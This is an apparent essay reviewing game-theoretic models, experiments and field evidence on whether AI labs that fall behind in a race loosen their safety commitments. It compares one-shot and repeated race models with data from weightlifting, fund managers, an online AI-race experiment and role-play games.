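In the no-information case, teams don't know even their own capability. The paper compares this to the AI research of its time, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team then has the same chance of winning, 1/n, and chooses the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain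 and loss balance when s = µ/(en), again capped at 1.

Putting numbers into the paper's formulas for two teams gives these average chances of disaster:

| µ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition, because no team can discover that it is weak or that a rival is close, so none has a special reason to take risks. Whether private or public information is more dangerous varies. With private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. With public information, the winner is reckless if the top two teams are close, whatever their level. When µ is large, so that capability matters much more than corner-cutting, the top two are more likely to be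 close than all the teams are to be weak, so public information is more dangerous. But public information is safer in the third row of the table, so the abstract is too simple when it says that danger increases the more the teams know.

These are also averages over many possible races. Publishing the teams' capabilities makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. For the labs of 2026, the effect of a new benchmark ranking would depend on whether it showed the leaders were closer together or further apart than they had thought.

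Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, so the team with the best score is more likely to win but not certain to. They find that the race is safer with public information than with private information, unless a small lead nearly decides the winner. In their main example, private information becomes safer once a score advantage of 0.1 gives a team more than about a 65% chance of winning. Luck also makes the trailing team's precautions matter more, because that team sometimes wins.

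They illustrate the model with historical races. When the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its progress with Sputnik, the United States sped up its own satellite program, while South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. But they picked these cases to fit the theory, and speeding up is not the same as cutting safety. Their example of the first atomic bomb is more relevant. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the United States went ahead with the Trinity test after calculations suggested this was very unlikely. They attribute the preference for speed partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain the final decision.

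Safety research can reveal who is ahead. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), more advanced projects produce dangerous test results more often, so a lab that publishes one also gives its rivals a hint about its progress. A rival that can still catch up then has more reason to hurry, although the confirmed danger also raises the expected harm from hurrying. The same news would discourage a rival that could not catch up.

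### Where the assumptions fail

Teams in the original model choose their safety level only once, so the model can't show whether a lab that cut its precautions in a close race would restore them after pulling ahead. It also leaves out the possibility that a lab slows down because it sees its rival slowing down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that firms that can see each other stop will all stop before the race passes a certain point. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same authors, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy, which is protective in the original one-decision model, can therefore be harmful when firms make repeated decisions.

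Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a team knows exactly how much time a shortcut saves and how much risk it adds. Labs don't know either precisely, as Anthropic found with its danger thresholds. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubts that safety and capability always conflict. Customers may reward careful companies, and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. This is a good objection to assuming that all safety work slows a team down, but some precautions, such as holding back a finished model for more testing, clearly take time, and the race model applies best to those.

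A close race is dangerous only if a team can get ahead by taking a shortcut. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that choose how fast to do research, with their safety effort held fixed. In an illustrative scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In the original model, by contrast, they would take no precautions at all, because they would always be exactly level. Gan notes that real open-source releases fall short of this ideal, because they come late and labs keep some of their research private.

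The winner-takes-all assumption looks doubtful too. Several labs already sell comparable models, and RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition between the United States and China as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, with no single finish line. If second place is still worth a lot, enmity is effectively low, and a small lead is enough for a high level of safety. Going second can also have advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes release AI too early to be first, but sometimes hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

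Finally, Bova and colleagues point out that the model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. That suits an existential catastrophe, but a lawsuit or a product recall falls mostly on the company responsible. If a disaster cost only the winner its payoff, the trailing team would get 1 − e by losing, regardless of the leader's safety level. It would then be indifferent between winning and losing when s − Δ = 1 − e. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.2.

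## Models of longer races: when the trailing side gambles and when it gives up

Labs make safety decisions repeatedly over years, and before each one they can check their position in the race. A lab that has fallen behind can carry on as usual, take a long shot, or stop trying to lead. Its best choice depends mostly on how far behind it is and who bears the losses if the long shot goes wrong.

### Why a trailing side gambles

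The economist Luís Cabral studied research races in which firms choose how widely the possible results of their research vary. A trailing firm in such a race can have good reason to pick the project with more variable results, because an average result is of little use to a firm that is losing.

Suppose a lab is 2 points behind on some measure of capability, its rival stands still, and there is time for one more project. A safe project adds 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A risky project loses 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If the results follow a normal distribution, the safe project must beat its average by two standard deviations for the lab to overtake its rival, which happens 2.3% of the time. The risky project must beat its average by 2.5 points, which is less than one of its standard deviations and happens 20% of the time. The risky project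 therefore makes the lab almost nine times as likely to win, even though its average result is worse.

The same project is a bad choice for a lab that is 2 points ahead, because it raises the chance of losing the lead from 2.3% to 31%.

| Position before the project | Chance of finishing ahead with the safe project | Chance with the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points ahead | 98% | 69% |
| Level | 50% | 43% |
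| 2 points behind | 2.3% | 20% |
| 6 points behind | Almost 0% | 1.5% |

With these numbers, the risky project is better for any lab more than a quarter of a point behind. The assumption that the rival stands still doesn't matter much. If the rival runs a safe project too, a lab 2 points behind overtakes it 8% of the time with the safe project and 21% with the risky one.

The risky project also helps a lab that is 6 points behind, but it raises that lab's chance of winning by only 1.5 percentage points, compared with 18 for a lab that is 2 points behind. The gamble may also use up money or damage the lab's reputation. If a lab dislikes those effects as much as losing 5 percentage points of its chance of winning, it gambles when it is 2 points behind but not when it is 6 behind.

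This argument is about research and only partly applies to safety. A bet on an untried design may waste a year of computing power without endangering anyone. And some ways of cutting safety are not gambles. Skipping a month of tests brings a release forward by about a month, which helps a leader as much as it helps a follower. The argument supports the common claim about AI races when the long shot is also the dangerous option, for example if a lab hands its research over to an AI system it can't supervise properly.

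### Why a distant follower slackens

Economists who study patent races have often found that falling behind makes a firm try less hard. Fudenberg and Koh credit Christopher Harris and John Vickers, who published models of such races in the 1980s, with studying "the discouragement of laggards". In those models, firms see each other's progress and respond to it.

A best-of-three contest shows how discouragement works. Two firms compete for a prize worth 1, which goes to the first to win two rounds. A firm's chance of winning a round is its share of the total effort in that round, and it pays for its effort whether it wins or loses.

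If each firm has won one round, the next round decides the race. Each firm spends 0.25 on it and expects to gain 0.25 after costs. When one firm leads 1–0, the leader gets 1 if it wins the next round. If it loses, it enters the deciding round, which is worth 0.25 to it, so it has 0.75 at stake. The follower has 0.25 at stake, because a win only takes it to another expensive round. The leader spends 0.14 and the follower 0.05. Both firms therefore spend the most in the deciding round, when they are level, and a firm that is one round behind spends less than a fifth as much.

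If cutting safety is like effort, in that a lab gives something up to gain speed, then a close race is more dangerous, and a lab that falls well behind has less reason to cut corners. The common claim predicts the opposite for followers. The two arguments disagree because effort requires the firm to give something up, while the gamble in the first example did not. Whether a trailing lab cuts safety therefore depends a lot on how much of the resulting harm would fall on the lab itself. Even a lab with a tiny chance of winning may take the risk if the public bears nearly all the harm, but a distant follower has more to lose than to gain if an accident would ruin it too.

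### Gambling with a danger that everyone shares

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, combines gambling and discouragement in one model. Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and moves up at random over time. In every period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that hurts both states. A state at the top level, however, can use the technology without risk.

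A state that waits may therefore learn to do the same thing safely, but its rival may win in the meantime.

A simplified version shows when the follower gambles. Let a disaster cost each state 1 and a rival's victory cost e, the enmity of the one-shot model. Suppose the follower is sure to lose if it waits, for a payoff of −e. If it acts now, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses anyway. Acting is better when

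e(w + d) > d.

If enmity (e) is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 10%, a capable follower with a 30% chance of winning should gamble, because 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.24, which is more than 0.1. A weak follower with a 2% chance should not, because 0.6 × (0.02 + 0.1) = 0.072, which is less than 0.1. Stafford and co-authors' full result has a similar form. Under certain conditions on the technology's risks, a race with a follower is more dangerous than a tie when enmity, multiplied by the chance that the follower's technology ends the race, exceeds a threshold.

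In such a race, the follower becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. In the one-shot model, by contrast, rivals that are exactly level take no precautions. But catching up makes the follower more careful only when enmity is high and the follower is capable. Otherwise, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the follower holds off until it draws level, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

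Stafford and co-authors compare this to the end of a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind accept that they have lost, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner.

A desperate follower can also make the leader less careful. If the leader expects its rival to do something reckless, it has a reason to end the race before the rival acts. So a lab that knows it is ahead could still loosen its safety commitments because of how it expects the lab behind to behave.

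The follower may also be the first to hold back. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states use their most powerful version whenever the risk of disaster from each use is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the follower holds back, and above 20% there is one in which the leader does too. Safety research that cut the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore lead the follower to stop holding back, making a disaster more likely overall.

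These results hold under several changes to the model, including more than two competitors and disasters that mainly hurt whoever causes them. The model's fit to AI labs is a bigger problem. In the model, the race ends when someone uses the technology successfully, whereas a lab that releases an AI system early has to compete again a few months later. Followers in the model also can't leave the race for good. If followers could, Stafford and co-authors expect that corner-cutting would be worst around the point where the follower gives up.

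In these models, keeping a careful leader only slightly ahead can be dangerous, because the follower may be close enough to gamble. Outsiders could reduce the danger by helping the follower catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. Stafford and co-authors are wary of both and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, describes a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, the size of the gap helps determine whether such a bargain can prevent a race.

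### Followers who cannot see the gap

A gap discourages a follower only if the follower knows about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this to explain why Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles backfired. He hoped the United States would think it was too far behind to compete, but the Americans couldn't see how many missiles the Soviets had, and they built faster. This fits the one-shot race with hidden capabilities, in which weak teams take the most risks.

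Their contrasting case is the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Most countries can see that they are far behind the nuclear powers, and several that could build a bomb, including Argentina and Brazil, have accepted help with civilian nuclear technology instead. North Korea, whose enmity toward its rivals is greater, built one anyway. This is suggestive at best, since alliances and the threat of retaliation also influence such decisions. But it suggests a useful distinction for AI between a lab that can see from public benchmarks that it is a year behind and a government that has to guess at a rival's secret project.

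Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. This suits AI better, since trailing labs' models can do harm too. Suppose the winner and loser affect overall safety equally, and neither state knows its own capability. Their formula then gives a safety level 25% lower than under the winner-only assumption if enmity is 0.5, and 50% lower if enmity is 1, as long as neither state was taking full precautions under that assumption. Safety falls because each state bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions, while its rival gets part of the benefit.

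### When the leader waits for its rival

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The level of AI that the world can handle safely, the safety threshold, rises at a fixed, slower rate. While the more advanced firm is above this threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment.

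In one possible equilibrium, the follower goes at full speed while the leader slows down or pauses. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety to catch up if necessary, then advance together only as fast as safety does. The follower's speed is harmless here because the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. So although this pattern resembles the common claim, it doesn't show that being behind made the follower a threat.

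The leader's restraint also depends on what it expects the follower to do next. In one example, safety improves at half of the firms' top speed and the leader starts slightly ahead. If the follower will keep racing after it catches up, the leader earns 0.3396 times its starting profit by slowing down and 0.3448 times by racing immediately, so it races even though the difference is only 1.5%. If the follower will slow down once it catches up, the leader prefers to wait for it.

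When the risk of disaster is moderate, firms may either race forever or keep a slow pace. When the risk is low enough, firms that start level at the safety threshold can't sustain a slow pace, and when it is high enough, racing forever stops being an equilibrium. A leader already far beyond the safety threshold keeps racing, since waiting would mean a long period of danger and lost growth. So a lead isn't enough to make a firm cautious. The firm must also believe that the danger is serious, that safety is within reach, and that slowing down won't let someone else win.

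Secrecy weakens the last of these. Suppose rivals see each other's models six months late, and safety improves at half the rate of a firm going at full speed. A firm that secretly goes at full speed then gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before anyone notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking work inside the labs.

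### Rivalry without a leader or a follower

Several other models concern competition between firms in the same position. They can explain why labs race in general, but can't show that trailing labs race harder.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said "I think so" when asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such firms don't stop. In their model, when each firm can see only after a delay that its rival has stopped, each wants to stop second. If neither has much confidence that the other is rational, they never stop, even when neither is losing.

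The evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) divides teams into safe ones, which spend resources on precautions, and unsafe ones, which move faster but may suffer a disaster and lose what they have gained. Suppose only the final prize matters and a team faces one equally capable, safe rival. Going unsafe changes its chance of winning from 50% to 1 − p, where p is its risk of disaster, so it gains by skipping precautions if p is below 50%. A disaster hurts only the team that causes it, so the model leaves out concern about a shared catastrophe. In the basic version, safe and unsafe teams move at different speeds, but there is no separate rule for a team that has fallen behind.

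In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding firms raises the risk. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of firms. So a trailing lab that raises money may well speed up, but not necessarily at the expense of safety.

Choi and colleagues model the timing of releases and find that premature release becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. Firms in their model sometimes wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, so being behind could make a firm more cautious, provided that being first isn't worth too much.

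Gan quantifies the effect of rivalry. In Gan's model, the common rule that stretches the three labs' race from 18 months to 69 also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, and sets the strength of competition to match. From these assumptions, the model calculates how much difference a common rule would make. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the rule lowers it to about 4%.

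Gan calculates how much safety a lab must gain before it accepts another month of delay. Under the common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard, roughly the expected number of catastrophes, by at least 0.0025. A racing lab requires 0.083, 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the fear of losing the commercial prize, and the rest from each lab counting only a third of the danger its speed creates.

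If every lab raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Labs could therefore tighten a safety commitment and undo part of the benefit by speeding up.

Gan models rivalry between identical labs that arrive together, so none of them is behind. In the case closest to an unequal race, one lab slows to the common-rule pace by itself. The other two then cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 57%. They ease off when their competitor falls behind, but not by nearly enough to replace a common rule.

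Gan's formulas also give a rough estimate of how rank might affect a lab's incentive to hurry. In the baseline, arriving a month earlier raises the expected payoff of a lab level with its rivals by 2.5%, because it improves the lab's odds of winning the prize. The gain is 2.1% for a lab that would arrive a year before or after two level rivals, and 1.3% if the gap is two years in either direction. This calculation holds the rivals' speed fixed, so it doesn't solve the unequal race. But it matches the patent-race result that level competitors have the most reason to hurry, and it shows no special effect of being behind.

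### Predictions by position

Whether a follower is near or distant depends on how much a shortcut would help it catch up. If dropping a round of tests saves two months, a lab one month behind could take the lead that way, but a lab a year behind could not. A follower can also move from one group to the other through its own choices, for instance by giving up enough safeguards to bring the leader within reach.

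The models mostly agree that a leader far ahead has less reason to cut corners than one in a close race. They disagree about a near follower, which gambles if a long shot takes few resources and the rival's victory would do it great harm, but slackens if competing takes more resources than the likely gain justifies. The models best support the claim that falling behind loosens safety commitments when the follower is close and strongly hostile to its rival. They support it much less for distant followers, so evidence that labs a year or more behind loosen their commitments more than others would count against several of these models, unless those labs bear little of the downside.

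| Model | Leader far ahead | Level rivals | Near follower | Distant follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot race | Takes full precautions | Take none | Takes very few | Takes more, unless enmity is extreme |
| Choice of variance | Plays safe | Play safe | Gambles | Gambles only if it costs almost nothing |
| Patent race | Eases off | Make the most effort | Slackens | Gives up |
| Race to use a dangerous technology, with high enmity | Can afford to wait | Are more careful than a near follower | Gambles, and may provoke the leader | Waits |
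| Race against a safety threshold, with cooperation | Slows down if safety is within reach | Advance at the pace of safety | Goes at full speed without adding risk | Goes at full speed without adding risk |
| Gan's formulas with unequal labs | Has less reason to hurry | Have the most reason to hurry | Has slightly less reason to hurry | Has much less reason to hurry |

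## Experiments and contest data on risk-taking by those who are behind

Some models of long races predict that a competitor who is slightly behind will gamble, while others predict that it will try less hard. Researchers have studied how people behave when they are behind, using players in an online AI race, athletes, fund managers and participants in role-playing games. In these settings, those slightly behind often take more risks than leaders, but the evidence that being behind makes people neglect safety is much weaker.

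### An online AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is the most direct test of the claim. Participants recruited online were paired, and each acted as a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Players could see their rival's past choices, progress, earnings and risk.

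The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players also earned a few points each round, always 1.4 more for Unsafe than for Safe. But choosing Unsafe more often raised the risk of a "setback" that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. This risk was the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, someone who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk. Only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback.

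The payoff formulas give these expected earnings, in points, for players who stick to one choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | Always Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, two players who always choose Safe do far better than two who always choose Unsafe. But a player who always chooses Safe is easy to exploit. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, a rival who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step. That rival runs only a 10% risk of a setback and can expect 99 points instead of 59. Teams in the one-shot race model undercut each other's precautions for the same reason.

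Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. Instead, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their taste for risk did not predict their choices.

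The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups, and the difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

### How strong is the finding about falling behind?

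After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns and found the result in their paper's title. They say it is exploratory. Such findings need extra caution because, with enough comparisons, some will look significant by chance.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players and estimates how the odds of an Unsafe choice depended on both players' previous choices and on how many steps ahead the player was. In the fullest version, which accounts for the player's first-round choice, the coefficient for position is −0.296 (p = 0.048). After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead therefore cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. A player who would choose Unsafe 58% of the time when level, the average rate in the experiment, would choose it 51% of the time when one step ahead and 65% when one step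 behind.

That would be a meaningful effect, but it depends on how the model is specified. When the model omits the first-round choice, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). In the preregistered type of model, it narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.064).

The effect also depends on what the player has just done. The analysis includes an interaction term of +0.466, which applies when the player's own last choice was Unsafe. It more than cancels the −0.296, so after an Unsafe choice, being ahead no longer makes a player more careful. Adding up the coefficients for each combination of previous choices gives the following:

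| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

The paper gives no significance test for the last three combinations, so their plus signs may be due to chance. But simpler versions of the analysis that pool all four combinations give a position coefficient of +0.106 or +0.065, neither significant at the 5% level. On average, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

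The results are hard to interpret partly because the experimenters didn't assign anyone to be behind. Both players started level, so a player could only be a step behind by choosing Unsafe two fewer times than the rival. Cautious players therefore tended to fall behind reckless ones, which could hide a real tendency to become more reckless after falling behind. Giving a randomly chosen player a head start would avoid this problem. Fernández Domingos and Han also report that winners tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers, but under these rules an outright winner must have done so.

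Another problem is the rule that losers can't suffer a setback, whereas trailing AI labs can still have accidents. Under this rule, a player who is sure to lose can choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the extra 1.4 points each round. A player who is sure to win has the opposite incentive, because in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, each Unsafe choice earns that player 1.4 points but adds about 7 points in expected losses. So a player who had given up and just wanted the points would look the same in the data as one desperate to catch up.

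### Players copied their rivals

A rival's last move predicted players' choices better than their own position did. The coefficient for the rival's move is 0.607 with the first-round choice included (p = 0.002) and 0.640 without it (p = 0.001). If a player had chosen Safe in the previous round, a rival's Unsafe choice in that round raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by 84% to 90%. For a player with a 58% chance of choosing Unsafe, that increase would raise the chance to about 72%.

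This fits the explanation that labs copy each other's safety policies whatever their rank, but it isn't conclusive either. Each choice reflects the whole history of the race, so the researchers warn against reading the coefficients as causes. This coefficient also falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the registered type of model. Still, the experiment supports copying better than it supports a fear of falling behind.

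To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who use one of four strategies:

- Always Safe
- Always Unsafe
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move

Simulated players tend to switch to strategies that earn more. If this tendency is strong, Always Unsafe takes over when the maximum risk is 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe when it is 60%, and Conditionally Safe when it is 90%. At 90%, the simulated players then almost never choose Unsafe, whereas the real players chose it 56% of the time. To fit the data, the researchers had to make the simulated players almost indifferent to earnings and more likely to switch strategies at random.

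With those settings, the model reproduces the general pattern that Unsafe choices are most common when the maximum risk is lowest. The researchers treat the two copying strategies as rough stand-ins for a player who reacts to the size of the gap, which is a reasonable simplification. But none of the four strategies responds to position, so the model's fit adds no evidence that falling behind matters.

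### Weightlifters take the most risk just below the medals

Weightlifting provides a cleaner measure of how position affects risk-taking. Athletes get six attempts, three in each of two kinds of lift, and announce a weight before each one. A heavier weight improves the score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely, so the announced weight shows how much risk the athlete chose, whether or not the lift succeeds.

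Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, analysed the announcements of 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and the World and European championships from 1990 to 2006. A lifter's rank moved up and down by about six places on average during a competition, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same lifter at different ranks in the same competition. Their results therefore don't simply reflect differences between strong and weak lifters.

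Athletes took more risk as their rank fell from first to sixth. In sixth place, they announced about 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Genakos and Pagliero estimate that the extra weight lowers the chance of a successful lift by about two percentage points. Below sixth place, risk-taking declined, returning to the leaders' level somewhere between 11th and 17th place, depending on the estimation method.

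This matches the models in which followers gamble only when they are close behind. Prizes probably explain much of the pattern. Only the top three get medals, and risk jumped most between first and second place and between third and fourth.

The gaps between athletes also affected their choices. Compared with lifters who had close rivals both above and below them, as most did, those with a close rival only above announced 1.2 kg more, and those with a close rival only below announced 1.2 kg less. Athletes also took more risk when many competitors had similar scores, but the effect of rank stayed the same. Rank and the closeness of the contest therefore both seem to matter, which suggests the same could be true of AI labs.

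Athletes attempting a given weight were at least 10% more likely to lift it when they were sixth than when they were first. Genakos and Pagliero think pressure is the most likely cause, since tiredness explained almost none of the difference and athletes also did worse at more prestigious events. The pressure of a race may therefore make leaders less safe even when they don't cut corners.

*Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments*, another study of professional sport, examined teams in a two-stage contest in which one side started with an advantage. It found that the teams behind did not take the extra risks that theory predicts for competitors with nothing to lose, and that leaders didn't behave as theory predicts either.

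### Fund managers and troubled firms

Investment funds are closer to AI labs in that their managers take risks mostly with other people's money. New investment flows mainly to the funds with the best results for the year. As *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains, this gives a manager who is trailing at mid-year a reason to take more risk.

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 American growth funds from 1976 to 1991. They measured risk by volatility, which is how much a fund's returns vary. Funds that were behind at mid-year raised their volatility in the second half by more than funds that were ahead.

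Later studies got mixed results, and Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified a flaw in the usual method. Suppose the market rises in the first half of the year. Many of the mid-year losers will be funds that happened to take unusually little risk. If their risk then returns to normal, it will look as though losing made their managers bolder, even if no manager changed strategy. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that trailing managers increased risk.

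Studies of safety frameworks face the same problem. A lab with unusually strict commitments may fall behind because of them and later relax them to the industry norm. It would then have loosened its commitments after falling behind, but not because of it.

*The who and how of hedge fund risk shifting*, a paper from the US government's Office of Financial Research, compares hedge funds at the bottom of the mid-year ranking with those at the top. In the second half of the year, the bottom funds' volatility was 0.2% higher on average, even after allowing for volatility's tendency to return to normal. Trailing managers account for most of this effect, but the best performers also raised their risk. The fund studies therefore support the claim that those who are behind take more risk better than they support the claim that leaders take less.

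Evidence about whole companies would be more useful, but it is harder to interpret. Genakos and Pagliero cite Bowman's 1982 work for the view that troubled firms take more risks than market leaders. But a troubled firm is performing below its own targets or needs, which is different from being behind a rival. A lab can trail its competitors while growing quickly, or lead them while running out of money. If financial trouble is what makes firms take risks, a lab's cash reserves may predict its safety decisions better than its benchmark ranking does.

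### Role-played AI races

None of these contests involves safety rules or governments. Role-playing exercises involve both, but they offer much less control. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024, which they describe in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*. Players usually form four teams, representing the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams divide their research effort between projects and take up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or launching a cyberattack. They can keep their moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

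In quite a few games, the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from completing the most advanced AI. These near followers gambled on hacking or military force rather than on weaker safeguards. After running the games, the facilitators were more worried about war between states.

Companies in the game that aimed for the most advanced AI tended either to ignore safety until the very end or to press governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such a system the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players knew a lot about AI risk and had argued for safety earlier in the game.

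The teams that refused to wait were in the lead, often alongside a rival that reached the same point on the same turn. This is consistent with a close race making everyone cut corners, but it does not show that followers cut more corners than leaders. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one of them usually cheated.

A team's identity also seemed to affect how cautious it was. Players representing China tended to put more effort into safety than those representing companies, and were at least as careful as those representing the US government. Since most players came from Europe and North America, this shows how they imagine Chinese leaders and can't be used to predict how those leaders would act. The facilitators noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president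 of the other.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged its outcomes and wrote the paper from their own recollections. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also compared notes between sessions, so their impressions aren't independent. They rarely report how many games followed a pattern, and instead use phrases like "quite a few". Many players belonged to groups interested in AI risk, and all five conference sessions took place at events run by the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common.

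The game's rules may also have produced some of the recklessness. Teams have formal victory conditions, and the game stops at a fixed point. A team that waits on the last turn fails to win, whereas a real company that waited would still be in business the next month. I think the game is somewhat useful for identifying possibilities that simpler models leave out, such as attacks on the leader, but not for estimating how likely they are.

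### From players to boards and ministries

Players in the AI race experiment received £2 for about 20 minutes of their time and could earn at most £5 more. The result is still useful despite these small stakes, because weightlifters whose medals and careers depended on the outcome also took more risk when they were slightly behind. But lifters, especially those low in the rankings, announced heavier weights at more prestigious events, so an experiment with a small prize may understate how much risk someone far behind would take for a very large one.

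Who suffers if something goes wrong probably matters more than the size of the prize, as the models of longer races also suggest. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, which Fernández Domingos and Han list as a limitation. Their results therefore can't show how a board would act if most of the harm fell on people outside the company.

Players also saw exactly what their rival had just chosen and how far ahead or behind they were. A lab can read a competitor's safety framework and try its released models, but it usually can't see which tests the competitor skipped. That gap in information makes direct copying harder. It may also mean that labs respond to rumours of corner-cutting, which the experiment did not include.

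Companies also differ from individual players because a decision to weaken a safeguard may pass through engineers, lawyers and directors, any of whom can object. This process might filter out the impulsive reactions that a quick game encourages, or it might spread responsibility so thinly that nobody objects. The experiment offers no evidence either way because one person made each company's decisions.

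The analogy is weakest for governments, which write rules for the companies choosing between fast and slow projects rather than making that choice themselves. Governments also answer to voters, who may see the race differently. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered American voters. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even when warned that it might give China the lead. President Trump and Senator Ted Cruz, among others, have used the same warning to argue against regulation.

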